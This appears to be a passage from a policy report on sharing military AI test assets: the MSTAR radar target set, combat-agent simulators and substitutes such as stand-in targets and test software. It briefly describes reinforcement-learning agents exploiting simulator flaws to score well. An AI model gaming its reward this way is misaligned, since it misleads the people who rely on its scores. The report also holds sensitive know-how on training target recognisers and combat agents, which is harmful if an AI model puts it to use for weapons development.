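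The United States withheld much of the data. The programme ran three collections between 1995 and 1997, and Zhu and colleagues report that the first two alone covered 36 types. The public part contains no American fighting vehicles. Russian readers could see in it how their own side's designs appeared to an American radar, and everyone else could see the equipment of the armies that had bought those designs.

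Researchers took up MSTAR quickly. AFRL's *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004) lists papers that used it, starting with a conference talk from November 1997. Wise and colleagues count 150 papers on the list by 2003. In August 2003, AFRL added a free software package, AdaptSAPS, and 41 people had downloaded it from its website by mid-January 2004. AFRL still lists MSTAR among its public data.

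AdaptSAPS let a target recogniser learn while it was being tested. The recogniser started with 72 pictures of one T-72 at one look-down angle and 72 pictures without a target. Ten "missions" of 120 pictures each then introduced new variants, decoy objects and harder backgrounds. After each answer, the software revealed whether the picture had contained a target. The recogniser's score was (E + 1 − D)/2, where E measures how far its stated confidence was from the truth and D measures how well it separated targets from everything else. Lower scores were better. Wise and colleagues told users that all the data was already public, so a developer could have trained on the test pictures beforehand.

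### How Chinese institutions used it

By 2016, Chinese researchers nearly matched American ones on the American set. That year, according to Zhu and colleagues, researchers at Wright State University and AFRL reached 99.4 percent accuracy on the standard ten-vehicle test, and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reached 99.1 percent.

Military institutions in China used MSTAR as well. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, explain in *SAR Image Target Recognition Based on Improved Residual Attention Network* that radar pictures of military targets are hard to get, so most Chinese research on automatic recognition uses MSTAR. They changed an existing neural network to suppress noise, which halved its size, and scored 99.6 percent. Training took about 48 minutes on an Alibaba Cloud server with an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre processor, so anyone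 with the data could afford this work.

In the same year, Zhang (2021) published MSTAR results from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police in *Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Target Recognition Based on Updated Classifier*. Scores have since come close to 100 percent. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 99.96 percent in *基于多注意力特征融合的SAR图像目标分类算法*, a Chinese-language paper on a network that combines several attention mechanisms.

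### Why 99 percent was less than it seemed

Shi and colleagues trained on pictures taken at a look-down angle of 17 degrees and tested on pictures taken at 15 degrees, a change that barely alters a signature. They also tried four versions of their network and chose the one with the best test score, which slightly inflates the result. To imitate partly hidden vehicles, they blackened up to 35 percent of the pixels at random, and the network still scored 99 percent. But a tree line hides one side of a vehicle and adds echoes of its own. Liu and colleagues, at another Chinese military university, criticise this kind of imitation because it doesn't match real obstruction.

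The setting was also too easy, because most public MSTAR pictures come from one grassy site and each vehicle sits in the middle of its frame. Years before Shaya's experiment, *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* cited recognition methods that did well on MSTAR even when the targets were hidden.

Scores were lower on harder tests. Zhu and colleagues report that leading neural networks scored about 77 percent on MSTAR pictures taken at 45 degrees or with the turret turned. Some older techniques scored above 90 percent on three vehicles at 45 degrees, though Zhu and colleagues doubt they would do as well with more vehicle types.

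They then collected their own set in 2021 and 2022, flying a five-kilogram radar on a drone over a defence park in Nanjing to record eight Chinese and Soviet tanks, guns and carriers, plus a J-6 fighter. Four standard networks that score near 100 percent on MSTAR scored between 81 and 90 percent when they were trained at 31 degrees and tested at 37. From 37 to 45 degrees they scored between 61 and 80 percent. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to wind, which pushed the drone off course and blurred the images.

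MSTAR also leaves much of a seeker's job untested. In practice, software first has to search a scene of a square kilometre or more and cut out anything that might be a vehicle, whereas MSTAR's target pictures are already cut out. A seeker must also reject vehicles that are not in its library and work against an enemy who uses decoys and nets. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, names uncertain targets, complex surroundings and growing countermeasures as the reasons recognition has been so hard to move from theory into use.

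### The Chinese successor

Liu and colleagues made ATRNet-STAR at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to China's armed forces. Even if each view is counted only once, the set has more than six times as many images as the public MSTAR set. It covers small cars, buses, lorries and special-purpose vehicles. The public files include a box around each vehicle, the vehicle's dimensions, the radar settings and the raw phase of the signal, which many earlier sets left out.

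Liu and colleagues wanted to replace MSTAR because scores on it no longer distinguished one method from another. Researchers had also devised more than 50 ways of dividing the set into training and test pictures, so their results were hard to compare. Many vehicles lacked pictures at steep angles, and the Americans had never released the full collection. Liu and colleagues still judge that no public set in three decades had fully surpassed MSTAR in its mix of targets, imaging conditions and data formats.

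The new set made the task look hard again. Some well-known networks scored below 5 percent in woodland, and Liu and colleagues have not found a good way to handle changes of scene or angle.

A dataset of civilian vehicles can still contribute to military capability. Liu and colleagues trained networks on their dataset, then gave them five examples of each type from three other collections. These networks recognised other vehicles and aircraft much better than networks first trained on ordinary photographs, but were little better on ships. The experiment suggests that a developer with only a few pictures of a tank could build a better recognition system by training it on lorries first.

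### What the MSTAR release gave away

MSTAR gave Chinese researchers data to practise on when they had few radar pictures of military vehicles. Zhu and colleagues write that research inside and outside China has relied mainly on this public set. Engineers could learn to build recognisers, compare their results with American ones and publish, without flying a radar. The data did not give China a working weapon, and a seeker that had learned to recognise the Alabama grass in the images would have failed elsewhere.

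Liu and colleagues also used MSTAR as a guide to building a better set, ATRNet-STAR. They modelled their classification of vehicles on MSTAR's, made a copy of its geometric test object, and kept its distinction between standard and harder test conditions. Their group had published several recognition methods before it released ATRNet-STAR, including the one that scored best in new scenes.

How much of this depended on the release is uncertain. The neural networks came largely from public research on ordinary photographs. By 2021 a university team could collect pictures of tanks with a small drone, so withholding MSTAR by then would have done little to slow China. The release probably saved the most time in the late 1990s and 2000s, when small radars were rare. The United States also benefited, since Chinese researchers published their methods and Liu and colleagues published their data.

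MSTAR is a discouraging precedent for a state that wants to make a rival's weapons safer. Passing it was weak evidence that a recogniser would behave well in the field, because a recogniser could pass by relying on the wrong features of an image. The dataset was useful for training despite being a weak test. A harder set with varied scenes would have given better evidence of safety, but it would also have been better training material.

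### More cautious releases

Later owners of military signatures have usually released less. A 2004 paper at a NATO research symposium used a set of nine vehicle types from the British defence company QinetiQ, with stronger background echoes and off-centre vehicles. Liu and colleagues do not list that set as open. AFRL used cars for some later public sets. One shows vehicles in the laboratory's car park, and *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a companion set of ten simulated civilian vehicles.

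Cranfield University in Britain restricted access even to pictures of scale models. *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Balleri, Aouf and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,728 pictures of models of the T-64 and T-72 tanks and the BMP-1 infantry carrier. The university's record is public, but the files are under permanent embargo "due to the nature of data", and researchers have to ask the lead author for access. The lead author can therefore check who is asking, but a researcher who receives the files can copy them.

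| Set | What it shows | Pictures | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Ten vehicles, eight of them Soviet-designed fighting vehicles | 14,557 | Public |
| QinetiQ | Nine vehicles | 4,006 | Not listed as open |
| SAMPLE | Ten vehicles, measured and simulated | 2,690 | Part public, whole set for US agencies and their contractors |
| Cranfield | Scale models of three Soviet vehicles | 1,728 | On request |
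| Nanjing | Eight ground weapons and a fighter | More than 9,900 | Not listed as open |
| ATRNet-STAR | 40 civilian vehicles | 194,324 | Public |

The DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, distributes a 185-gigabyte image database for target recognition. The database is cleared for public release, but the centre has the final say over who gets it. It can refuse an obvious rival, but its screening won't catch a student who later passes on a copy.

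SAMPLE is the most revealing of the cautious releases. It pairs measured MSTAR pictures with simulated pictures of the same vehicles at the same angles. Its makers corrected errors in computer models from the MSTAR programme and used photographs from the collection to set each door and hatch as it was when the vehicle was measured. They had to check details as small as the radar's 3-centimetre wavelength. The public part includes the American M1 tank and M2 infantry fighting vehicle, so AFRL has published a small number of signatures of American equipment.

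### Training on simulated signatures

SAMPLE exists because a recogniser that learns from simulated pictures often fails on real ones. Its makers trained a standard network on measured pictures, and the network recognised ten vehicles almost perfectly in pictures taken from a similar height. When it trained only on simulated pictures, its score on the measured ones fell sharply. A simulated tank stands on the wrong kind of ground, and the network may also rely on tiny features of the simulation that no real radar produces.

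Researchers have since closed much of the gap on this set. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained only on SAMPLE's simulated pictures and scored above 95 percent on the measured ones. They did this by varying the training pictures, changing the network and its loss function, and combining several networks. This is a best case, because SAMPLE's computer models match the measured vehicles down to the hatches. A developer who has to guess at a foreign tank's fittings would probably do worse.

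Zhu and colleagues report a smaller benefit on harder pictures. They used simulated data to help a network recognise three MSTAR vehicles at 45 degrees, and it reached 79.3 percent, slightly better than other neural networks. The Nanjing group tried four networks on its own pictures. One was a design from Inkawhich and colleagues' American research on SAMPLE, and it scored best of the four at the steepest angle, with 80 percent.

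Publishing paired pictures can therefore help developers recognise vehicles that the set doesn't contain. A developer who learns from a published T-72 how to train on simulated pictures can apply the method to any vehicle they have a good computer model of. American developers already train this way. In slides on its upgraded SAR recogniser, Sandia National Laboratories attributes better identification partly to better prediction of signatures from computer models.

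As simulation improves, withholding measured pictures of a vehicle will protect it less, and an accurate computer model of it will become more sensitive. For now, to simulate a vehicle, a rival would need to know its shape and fittings to within a few centimetres. The rival would also want some measured pictures, because it could not otherwise tell whether its simulated tank looked like the real one.

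## Can a test simulator be used to train combat agents?

A simulator that imitates a whole engagement can train an agent, as well as produce pictures for training a recogniser. An agent is software that responds to what it observes by choosing a series of actions, such as turns, climbs and missile launches. It learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning, the method that Chen and colleagues applied to language models.

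### How an agent learns in a simulator

Suppose an agent flies the launcher-hunting drone. The simulator sets up a scenario, say a stretch of desert with one launcher and 20 buses, and sends the agent an observation, such as the drone's position, speed and radar readings. The agent picks an action, such as turning left. The simulator moves the drone and the vehicles forward by a fraction of a second, then returns a new observation and a reward. The reward might be 10 points for finding the launcher, minus 100 for hitting a bus and zero at most other moments. This cycle repeats until the run ends and the simulator resets the scenario. After a batch of runs, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely.

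In symbols, the agent's policy π_θ(a|o) is the probability that it takes action a after observation o, given its weights θ. The rewards in run i add up to a total R_i, and the average over N runs is

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ R_i

A tester keeps θ fixed and reports J. A trainer uses the same runs to estimate which change in the weights would raise J:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i (R_i − b) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_it | o_it)

Here t is the time step within a run, and b is a baseline, often the average score. If one run ends with 10 points and another with minus 100, the average is minus 45. The algorithm makes the actions in the first run more likely and those in the second less likely, each with a weight of 55. The formula uses only observations, actions and scores, so the learner can train without the simulator's code as long as it can run the simulator many times.

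A simulator that tests a drone already sets up scenarios, supplies observations, carries out the agent's actions, scores the results and restarts. Training requires only the addition of a learning algorithm, and good ones are public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) traces most of the field's work to a handful of published algorithms.

### Software that treats testing and training alike

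Companies that build tests for language-model agents now design them for training as well as testing. A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated task that an agent attempts many times, learning from a reward after its actions. NVIDIA's *Benchmarks* page, in the documentation for its NeMo Gym software, says, "All environments can be used for training." A benchmark in NeMo Gym is an environment with a fixed set of questions and rules for a fair comparison. For example, the same program scores mathematical answers in a training set and in the GSM8K benchmark of school problems.

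Tinker, a model-training service from the company Thinking Machines, works the same way. According to its *Customizing Benchmarks* guide, the functions that prepare benchmarks and training return the same kind of object, and both end in a step that returns a reward. A developer can therefore write a task once and use it for both.

*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard so that any platform can use any agent benchmark for evaluation, training or data generation. The standard includes commands that reset a task and return a reward. It also lets benchmark designers attach hidden information, such as the correct answers, to help explain why an agent failed. Lacoste and colleagues point out that this information can also help in training, because a model that sees it can teach one that doesn't.

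These products are built for office and programming tasks, but they use the reset-and-step pattern from Gym, an older open standard for reinforcement learning. Air-combat researchers use the same pattern, so a developer can connect existing learning software to a combat simulator with little extra work.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The clearest military case is DARPA's 2019–2020 competition to find out whether software could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe how their team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built one arena for both training and testing. It combined the laboratory's own software with JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft flies. The eight competing teams had to supply only their agents.

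The laboratory also built the opponents and gave them to the teams before the first event so that the teams could train against them. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, while the best learned by fighting earlier copies of itself, a method known as self-play. After about four months, the leading teams' agents flew recognisable fighter manoeuvres. In the final in August 2020, an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five simulated fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 instructor course.

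Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how Lockheed Martin trained the runner-up, which also beat an instructor-course graduate 5–0. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

D = (3000 − d)/2500

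At 1,000 feet the damage rate is 0.8 per second, so an opponent with one unit of health would last 1.25 seconds. The environment's reward came from the same damage figure that decided the fight.

An untrained agent learns little from that reward alone because it almost never gets its nose on the target. Pope and colleagues therefore used their knowledge of air combat to write extra rewards that gave the agent feedback more often. They trained three agents with different fighting styles and another to switch between them. Pierron and Lahire report that the three styles took nearly a month to train and the switching agent up to a week, on a rented server with 64 processors. A state that receives a simulator and its scoring rule would need engineers who can do this work, although published papers now explain much of it.

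### Training in the Pentagon's combat simulator

DARPA planned its arena for training from the start. Researchers later made a training environment out of the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a standard Pentagon tool for simulating combat. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a 2020 report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues connected AFSIM to open-source learning software. Their agents planned highly simplified missions against a surface-to-air missile site. Strike aircraft learned to coordinate with a jammer or a decoy without being scripted to do so.

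But training was unreliable. Basic algorithms were inefficient and sometimes lost what they had learned, though a newer one that limits the size of each update helped. Small choices in the reward changed the agents' behaviour unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues could not say how much computing a realistic mission would take, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites. They argue for simulation because there are few real missions to learn from, and nearly all of those succeeded.

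*Reinforcement Learning for Team Based Air Combat Maneuvering Decisions* (Combs, 2024), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes using AFSIM to train two uncrewed aircraft with directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, for close combat against two opponents. The aircraft learned first with frequent rewards, then with sparse ones to encourage new tactics. Combs also varied the weapon's characteristics to see how they changed the fighting and to inform future weapon designs. A rival could use a shared simulator both to train agents and to decide what to build.

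Together these two studies show that a general-purpose combat simulator can become a training environment, but not that it produces agents ready for war.

### A small environment can be enough to start

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes Tunnel, an environment that an Air Force test pilot built in fewer than 300 lines of code. It uses a public model of F-16 flight and sets a simple task: fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a tunnel without touching the walls. One person added missile zones, terrain and an out-of-date map of enemy positions in less than a week.

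Search argues that simulators built for people are often awkward for training agents. They reproduce details such as cockpit layout that help a human but are irrelevant to an algorithm, and they can be hard to change. Commercial defence simulators can take a long time to learn, even for those who have access.

Tunnel also gives reason not to expect too much from reinforcement learning. Agents trained this way reached the end only some of the time, even in the best setup. A network that copied an existing autopilot reached it reliably, as did a simple controller with a few fixed formulas. If a test simulator comes with a competent scripted pilot, a recipient can record the pilot's actions and train an agent to imitate them without a reward.

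### What Chinese researchers have published

Researchers at Chinese institutions have their own simulators. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes one for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. It was released with its code in August 2026. One author is at a Beijing university and the other is at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, where Shi and colleagues did their MSTAR work. The simulator includes American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22 fighters and versions of the American AIM-120 missile, using public or simplified data.

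An agent in BVR Sim chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire, while a separate controller for each aircraft moves its rudder and other control surfaces. Sun and Tan trained an agent only on the F-16, then had it fly each of four other fighters in 960 fights against a scripted opponent. It won 45.5 percent when each aircraft had its own controller, but 13.2 percent when all of them used the F-16's. On the F-22, it won 80 percent with the F-22's own controller and none with the F-16's. Tactics learned on one aircraft can thus carry over to others, but only if each has an accurate controller.

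Other Chinese groups have used WUKONG, a closed simulator that appears in four of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate. The work began in 2020 with one-on-one duels between aircraft and later moved on to teams. For a 2024 study, the researchers trained their agents on five desktop processors and two consumer graphics cards. The results are hard to check because the simulator is closed. The agents could also always see their opponents.

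A Chinese team therefore doesn't need an American simulator to teach an agent the basics of air combat, and would gain more from the parts of one that describe real American equipment.

### Which parts of a simulator carry capability?

The table separates the parts that public software already supplies from what a detailed military version could add.

| Part | What is already public | What a military version could add |
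|---|---|---|
| Flight physics | JSBSim and its models of several American fighters | Measured performance of newer aircraft |
| Sensors and weapons | Simplified radars and missile equations | True detection ranges, blind spots and missile reach |
| Enemy behaviour | Scripted opponents and self-play | Intelligence on how a particular air force fights |
| Scenarios | Generated starting positions and team sizes | Expected battlefields and mixes of forces |
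| Scoring | Points for hits, survival and wasted missiles | A military's own view of acceptable risk |

Flight physics is the most public part of a simulator. Eight of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's table used JSBSim, an open simulator. Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, and Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology have also published a JSBSim environment, *BVR Gym* (2024). B-ACE, another open simulator, instead uses a simpler flight model in a free game engine, which suits research on how several aircraft should cooperate.

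Sensor and weapon models matter more because governments usually keep the performance of their radars and missiles secret. The equations are ordinary physics. For example, Sun and Tan calculate the drag on a missile as

D = ½ρV²CS

where ρ is the density of the air, V the missile's speed, C a drag coefficient that changes with speed and S a reference area. Anyone can write this down, but the values of C for a real missile come from wind tunnels and test firings. Its thrust and guidance rules are equally hard to guess. In one simulated shot from 16 nautical miles, Sun and Tan changed only the guidance rule, and the missile reached its target in 28 seconds instead of 36. A pilot or agent that had practised against the slower version would have eight seconds less to escape than it expected. This is a single case, and the original flight records are lost, but *BVR Gym* makes the same general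 point that small differences in equipment can change the outcome drastically.

As with a signature library, who benefits from a simulator depends on whose equipment it models. With an accurate model of an American missile, Chinese combat agents could practice evading it thousands of times.

The recipient can partly replace a simulator's enemy behaviour through self-play, which produces strong opponents without any intelligence about a real air force. But an agent that has fought only copies of itself may be unprepared for pilots who fight differently. If the giver supplies opponents that imitate its own pilots, the recipient can practise against the tactics it would face in a fight with the giver. Scenarios and scoring rules are easier to invent than realistic opponents.

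Engineers may also have checked a military simulator as a whole against real flights. That checking can be slow, as the years of delay to the F-35 simulator show. Anyone who receives the simulator benefits from the checking without having to fly the tests.

### Why speed matters

In a hypothetical example, a simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time would complete a 5-minute engagement in 3 seconds. One processor core would complete 1,200 engagements an hour, and 1,000 cores would complete 1.2 million, giving the agent 100,000 hours of simulated flying.

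The speed is realistic for simple simulators. On one desktop computer, BVR Sim ran a fight between two aircraft at 104 times real time. With eight aircraft on each side, it ran at about 17 times real time, which would reduce the invented example to roughly 200,000 engagements an hour. The agent's own calculations would slow both simulations.

Many detailed simulators are much slower, and the most realistic ones run the drone's actual software in real time, which can be fast enough for testing but too slow for much training. In one demonstration, Sun and Tan trained pairs of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps. If each step covered 0.4 seconds, as in their supplied benchmarks, that was 2,500 hours of simulated flight. Their simulator could produce that in under two days on a single computer, but a real-time simulator would need 104 days. The real-time simulator would need only about ten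 days to run a test of 3,000 engagements of 5 minutes each.

This makes a slow simulator less useful for building combat agents, but it can still contribute to harm. A recipient could train agents in a fast public simulator and use the slow, accurate one to choose the best of them, just as it could use a labelled test set to choose between recognisers. Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing speed against accuracy within a single simulator, but developers can also use two together.

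### Agents that exploit the simulator

A learning algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, every agent knew its opponent's exact position, and the gun did damage whenever the aircraft pointed the right way, because the simulator did not model bullets. Heron's agent won largely through very accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect information was unrealistic. A real pilot has to find the opponent with sensors and then hit it, so Heron's 5–0 result is weaker evidence about real combat than it seems.

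Even a seemingly harmless detail of the training setup can mislead an agent. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned in simulation to fly a small aircraft and intercept a target. The researchers at first gave the agent the time elapsed since the engagement began. This made it perform worse in real flight, where the software ran continuously and a human operator switched the agent's control of the aircraft on and off. Removing this input improved its performance. The agent also swung the rudder back and forth in both simulation and real flight. The researchers tested two explanations for this but confirmed neither.

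Poor generalization also limits agents that move between simulators. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, notes that most air-combat agents fail in settings only slightly different from the one they trained in.

An agent that has learned a shared simulator's flaws will score well in it but may still behave badly in the air. As with a test set used for training, the rival would need other evidence of how well the agent performs, from a different simulator or real flights.

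### From simulation to flight

Flight tests show a gap between simulation and real flight, but also that developers can overcome it. In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard, against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. The flights took place less than three years after software first flew F-16s in DARPA's simulated dogfights.

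Closing the gap between simulation and flight took further work. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, over which the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. By the end, an agent had flown dogfights against a human pilot. Fast correction was also important. According to AFRL, the X-62A's safety system let the team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

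Those flights still left out much of real combat. According to Search, the X-62A's agent received its opponent's data directly from the other aircraft and did not have to detect it. Developers have since started to remove that advantage. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* describes 2025 flights in which Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, manoeuvred a Gripen E against a crewed fighter using data from the Gripen's own sensors, and told the pilot when to fire. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the X-62A had used infrared data to guide itself into position against a T-38 jet.

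By then, agents were also no longer flying only special test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, though its programme manager said many hard questions remained about how such agents would perform in the confusion of war. In November, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios after millions of hours of simulated flight.

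A shared simulator would not give a rival these flight tests, but a state with fighters and test ranges can run its own. The state can also train an agent to cope with errors in the simulator. The small interceptor's developers randomly varied values in their simulation by up to 30 percent during training so that the agent could not rely on exact ones. Blurring a simulator's figures before sharing it is therefore less effective as a safeguard. Small errors in an aircraft's drag or engine power might barely slow a developer who trains this way, but random variation cannot supply a radar mode or enemy tactic that the simulator leaves out.

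## Can stand-in targets, recipes and test software be shared instead?

Even if a simulator's figures are blurred, the rival still receives the simulator. A more cautious provider would keep the asset and send a less revealing substitute. This is the simplest kind of withholding scheme, an arrangement that lets another party use or benefit from a test asset without receiving it. Governments and companies have already tried several substitutes, including harmless objects, instructions for building a test, testing software and lists of warning signs.

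### Calibration objects

A stand-in target is a generic, invented or civilian object that testers use in place of a sensitive one. One example is SLICY, the geometric test object in MSTAR, which is a block fitted with flat plates, corners and cylinders, one of them hollow. These shapes reproduce the main ways a vehicle reflects a radar pulse. A flat plate sends the pulse back in one bounce, two plates at a right angle in two, and a three-sided corner in three. Engineers know every dimension of the block, so they can calculate its expected radar image and check their radar or simulator against it.

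SLICY reveals nothing about any army's vehicles, but it is nearly useless for training a recogniser. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that most studies leave SLICY out of their recognition tests.

A simulator that has passed the SLICY check is more useful to a weapon builder than SLICY itself. *A Multiple Radar Approach for Automatic Target Recognition of Aircraft* (2017) reports that simulated images of the block from 16 angles nearly matched those of a real concrete one, and then applies the simulator to aircraft. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (Yue and Xu, 2026) describes newer software from Fudan University that breaks a shape into plates, cylinders and spheres, works out which of them reflect radar together, and calculates the image from any angle.

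After SLICY, Yue and Xu ran the software on a ship and on the Ju-390, a six-engined German bomber from the Second World War whose shape they took from a public collection. Preparing the bomber took 19 minutes on a desktop processor, and each new view then took less than a second. The commercial simulator they compared it with took from three hours to more than three days per view. The work on SAMPLE showed that developers can train recognisers on simulated pictures, so a harmless object can help someone build a simulator that produces training pictures of dangerous ones.

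### Generic aircraft and submarines

Aircraft designers similarly publish calculated radar cross sections for shapes that nobody else can obtain, so nobody else can check the calculations. *Adding a Reproducible Airplane Model to the Austin RCS Benchmark Suite* (Kelley, Maicke and colleagues, 2020) offered a public shape instead. It came from Lockheed Martin's work on an AFRL design programme that already kept proprietary information to a minimum. Even so, Kelley's team complained of a lack of precedents for sharing complex targets.

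Several of the team's choices made the shape less revealing. It released one fixed design instead of the adjustable family that engineers had used to study trade-offs, closed off the engine intakes and exhausts, and used simple materials. The team then printed two scale models, 47 and 23 centimetres long, measured them bare and with a coat of silver paint, and published the shape with the results. Other laboratories can now run their own software on the same shape and compare results. But engine ducts are among the strongest reflectors on many aircraft seen from the front, and stealth aircraft also rely on absorbing coatings. A program that correctly predicts the results for the closed, silver-painted model has not been tested on either.

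*The Austin RCS Benchmark Suite*, which includes this aircraft, has grown to 1,303 calculation problems, 83 of them with reference answers. Sonar engineers have a generic submarine for the same purpose. It has features common in modern submarines but, according to the simulation-software company COMSOL, does not represent any actual class. Navies can use it to compare predictions of how strongly a hull reflects sound without disclosing the shape or coating of their own boats.

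NATO researchers have learned a lot from a generic aircraft shape. *Leveraging the Alliance's Effort in Fighter Aircraft Design* (Schütte and Cummings, 2021) describes a series of research groups that began with SACCON, an invented uncrewed combat aircraft. The first group tested whether computer models of airflow could predict the aircraft's stability. The models did well in steady flight, but their predictions for hard manoeuvres still needed work. The next group added control surfaces and tested a wider range of speeds. A third redesigned SACCON into a more realistic aircraft, taking account of engines and radar signature, without any new wind-tunnel tests.

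Another group tested new flight controls in the air on two demonstrator aircraft. Schütte and Cummings write that the work on these aircraft contributed to national research programmes, and they link the flight tests to a 2019 DARPA request for new control ideas. SACCON let each country keep its own designs private while all of them learned to design better ones. That was the purpose among allies, but a rival that joined such a group would learn the same things.

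A stand-in mainly protects the particular object it replaces, and does much less to protect the methods that partners develop while working on the stand-in.

### Recipes for a test set

A giver could also send only a recipe instead of an object or pictures. The recipe would set out the conditions a test set should cover, how many examples it needs, how to label them and how to score the results. Each side would then build the test set from its own data. For the launcher-hunting drone, a recipe might call for 3,000 civilian lorries on five kinds of ground and from four viewing angles, with two people labelling each picture and separate scores for each condition.

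A recipe can also include checks on the finished set. One of the most useful would have caught the flaw that let Shaya's network name vehicles from the grass around them. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a Pentagon-funded tool, explains how to measure whether the vehicle type Y depends on some recorded condition M, such as the place:

I(Y; M) = Σ P(y, m) log [P(y, m) / (P(y)P(m))]

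Here P(y, m) is the share of pictures that show type y at place m, and P(y) and P(m) are the overall shares of that type and that place. The tool divides the result by the entropy of Y or of M, whichever is smaller, to give a score from 0 to 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Suppose half the pictures show tanks and half show lorries. If each type is split evenly between two sites, the score is 0. If nine-tenths of the tanks are at one site and nine-tenths of the lorries are at the other, the score is 0.53, and a network could get 90 percent right from the ground alone. The check works only for conditions that somebody recorded.

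Much of this general advice is already public, so a rival gains little from receiving it again. Besides the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, anyone can download its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers systems that act with little or no human involvement. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of such systems. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists questions a team can use to assess its own testing, such as whether its metrics suit the task and the setting.

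A recipe also leaves the time-consuming work to the recipient. ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years even though its makers could borrow the design of MSTAR. A more specific recipe would save the recipient some mistakes but might expose the giver's weaknesses. If it included an unusual number of launchers under netting at steep angles, the recipient could guess that the giver's recognisers perform poorly in those conditions, and buy more netting to hide its launchers.

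The bigger drawback is that scores from two home-made test sets are not comparable. If one country reports 95 percent and the other 90, the difference may come from the pictures rather than the AI systems. A country could follow every rule in the recipe and still choose clear days, parked vehicles and tidy backgrounds. The recipe would improve testing in a country that wanted to test well, but the other country would have to trust its reported score.

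### The Pentagon's public test software

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme funded from 2023 to 2029, develops software for testing AI. Its first tools were for models that classify pictures or find objects in them. CDAO's February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, list 11 tools and mark five as already open source, including IBM's collection of methods for deliberately fooling a model. Testers needed an email address from the US military, the government or a research centre that works for it to get the programme's current tools.

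More of the software has since become public. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters pictures to imitate realistic operating conditions, so testers can see when a model starts to fail. The slides did not mark it as open, but its developer has released it, along with a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that led to a model's answer. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says other developers are free to use, extend and modify both. DataEval is also open source and had reached version 1.1.0 by August (DataEval, 2026).

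The data stays private. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* describes an interface that brings the JATIC tools together, with users supplying their own models and data sets. A Chinese tester can therefore download the code for measuring how well a recogniser works in bad conditions, but not the pictures the Pentagon uses to test its own. Some code may also be unreleased. Kitware's *nrtk-jatic*, the documentation for a companion package, has a page on requesting public release, which suggests that at least some of the work is reviewed first.

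### Does a tool that finds gaps also improve training?

DataEval's developers intend the software to help teams improve models as well as test them. DataEval's *Supported Roles* describes an invented team building a target recogniser from a small set of pictures. The tool shows that the set has too few pictures taken at night, and the manager pays for more. After training, every candidate model fails on one type of truck. The team collects more pictures of that truck, and two of the models then meet the requirement. A tester runs both on held-back pictures and finds that one misses partly hidden objects and the other misses distant ones.

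The example is fictional, so it shows how the tool fits into training but not how much it helps. Other documents describe the same use. OpenTeams' *dataeval Bias Tutorial* advises users to correct an uneven dataset by adding or removing data. Another DataEval function supports active learning by ranking unlabelled images for people to label. CDAO tells testers that their results should inform which data to collect and label next.

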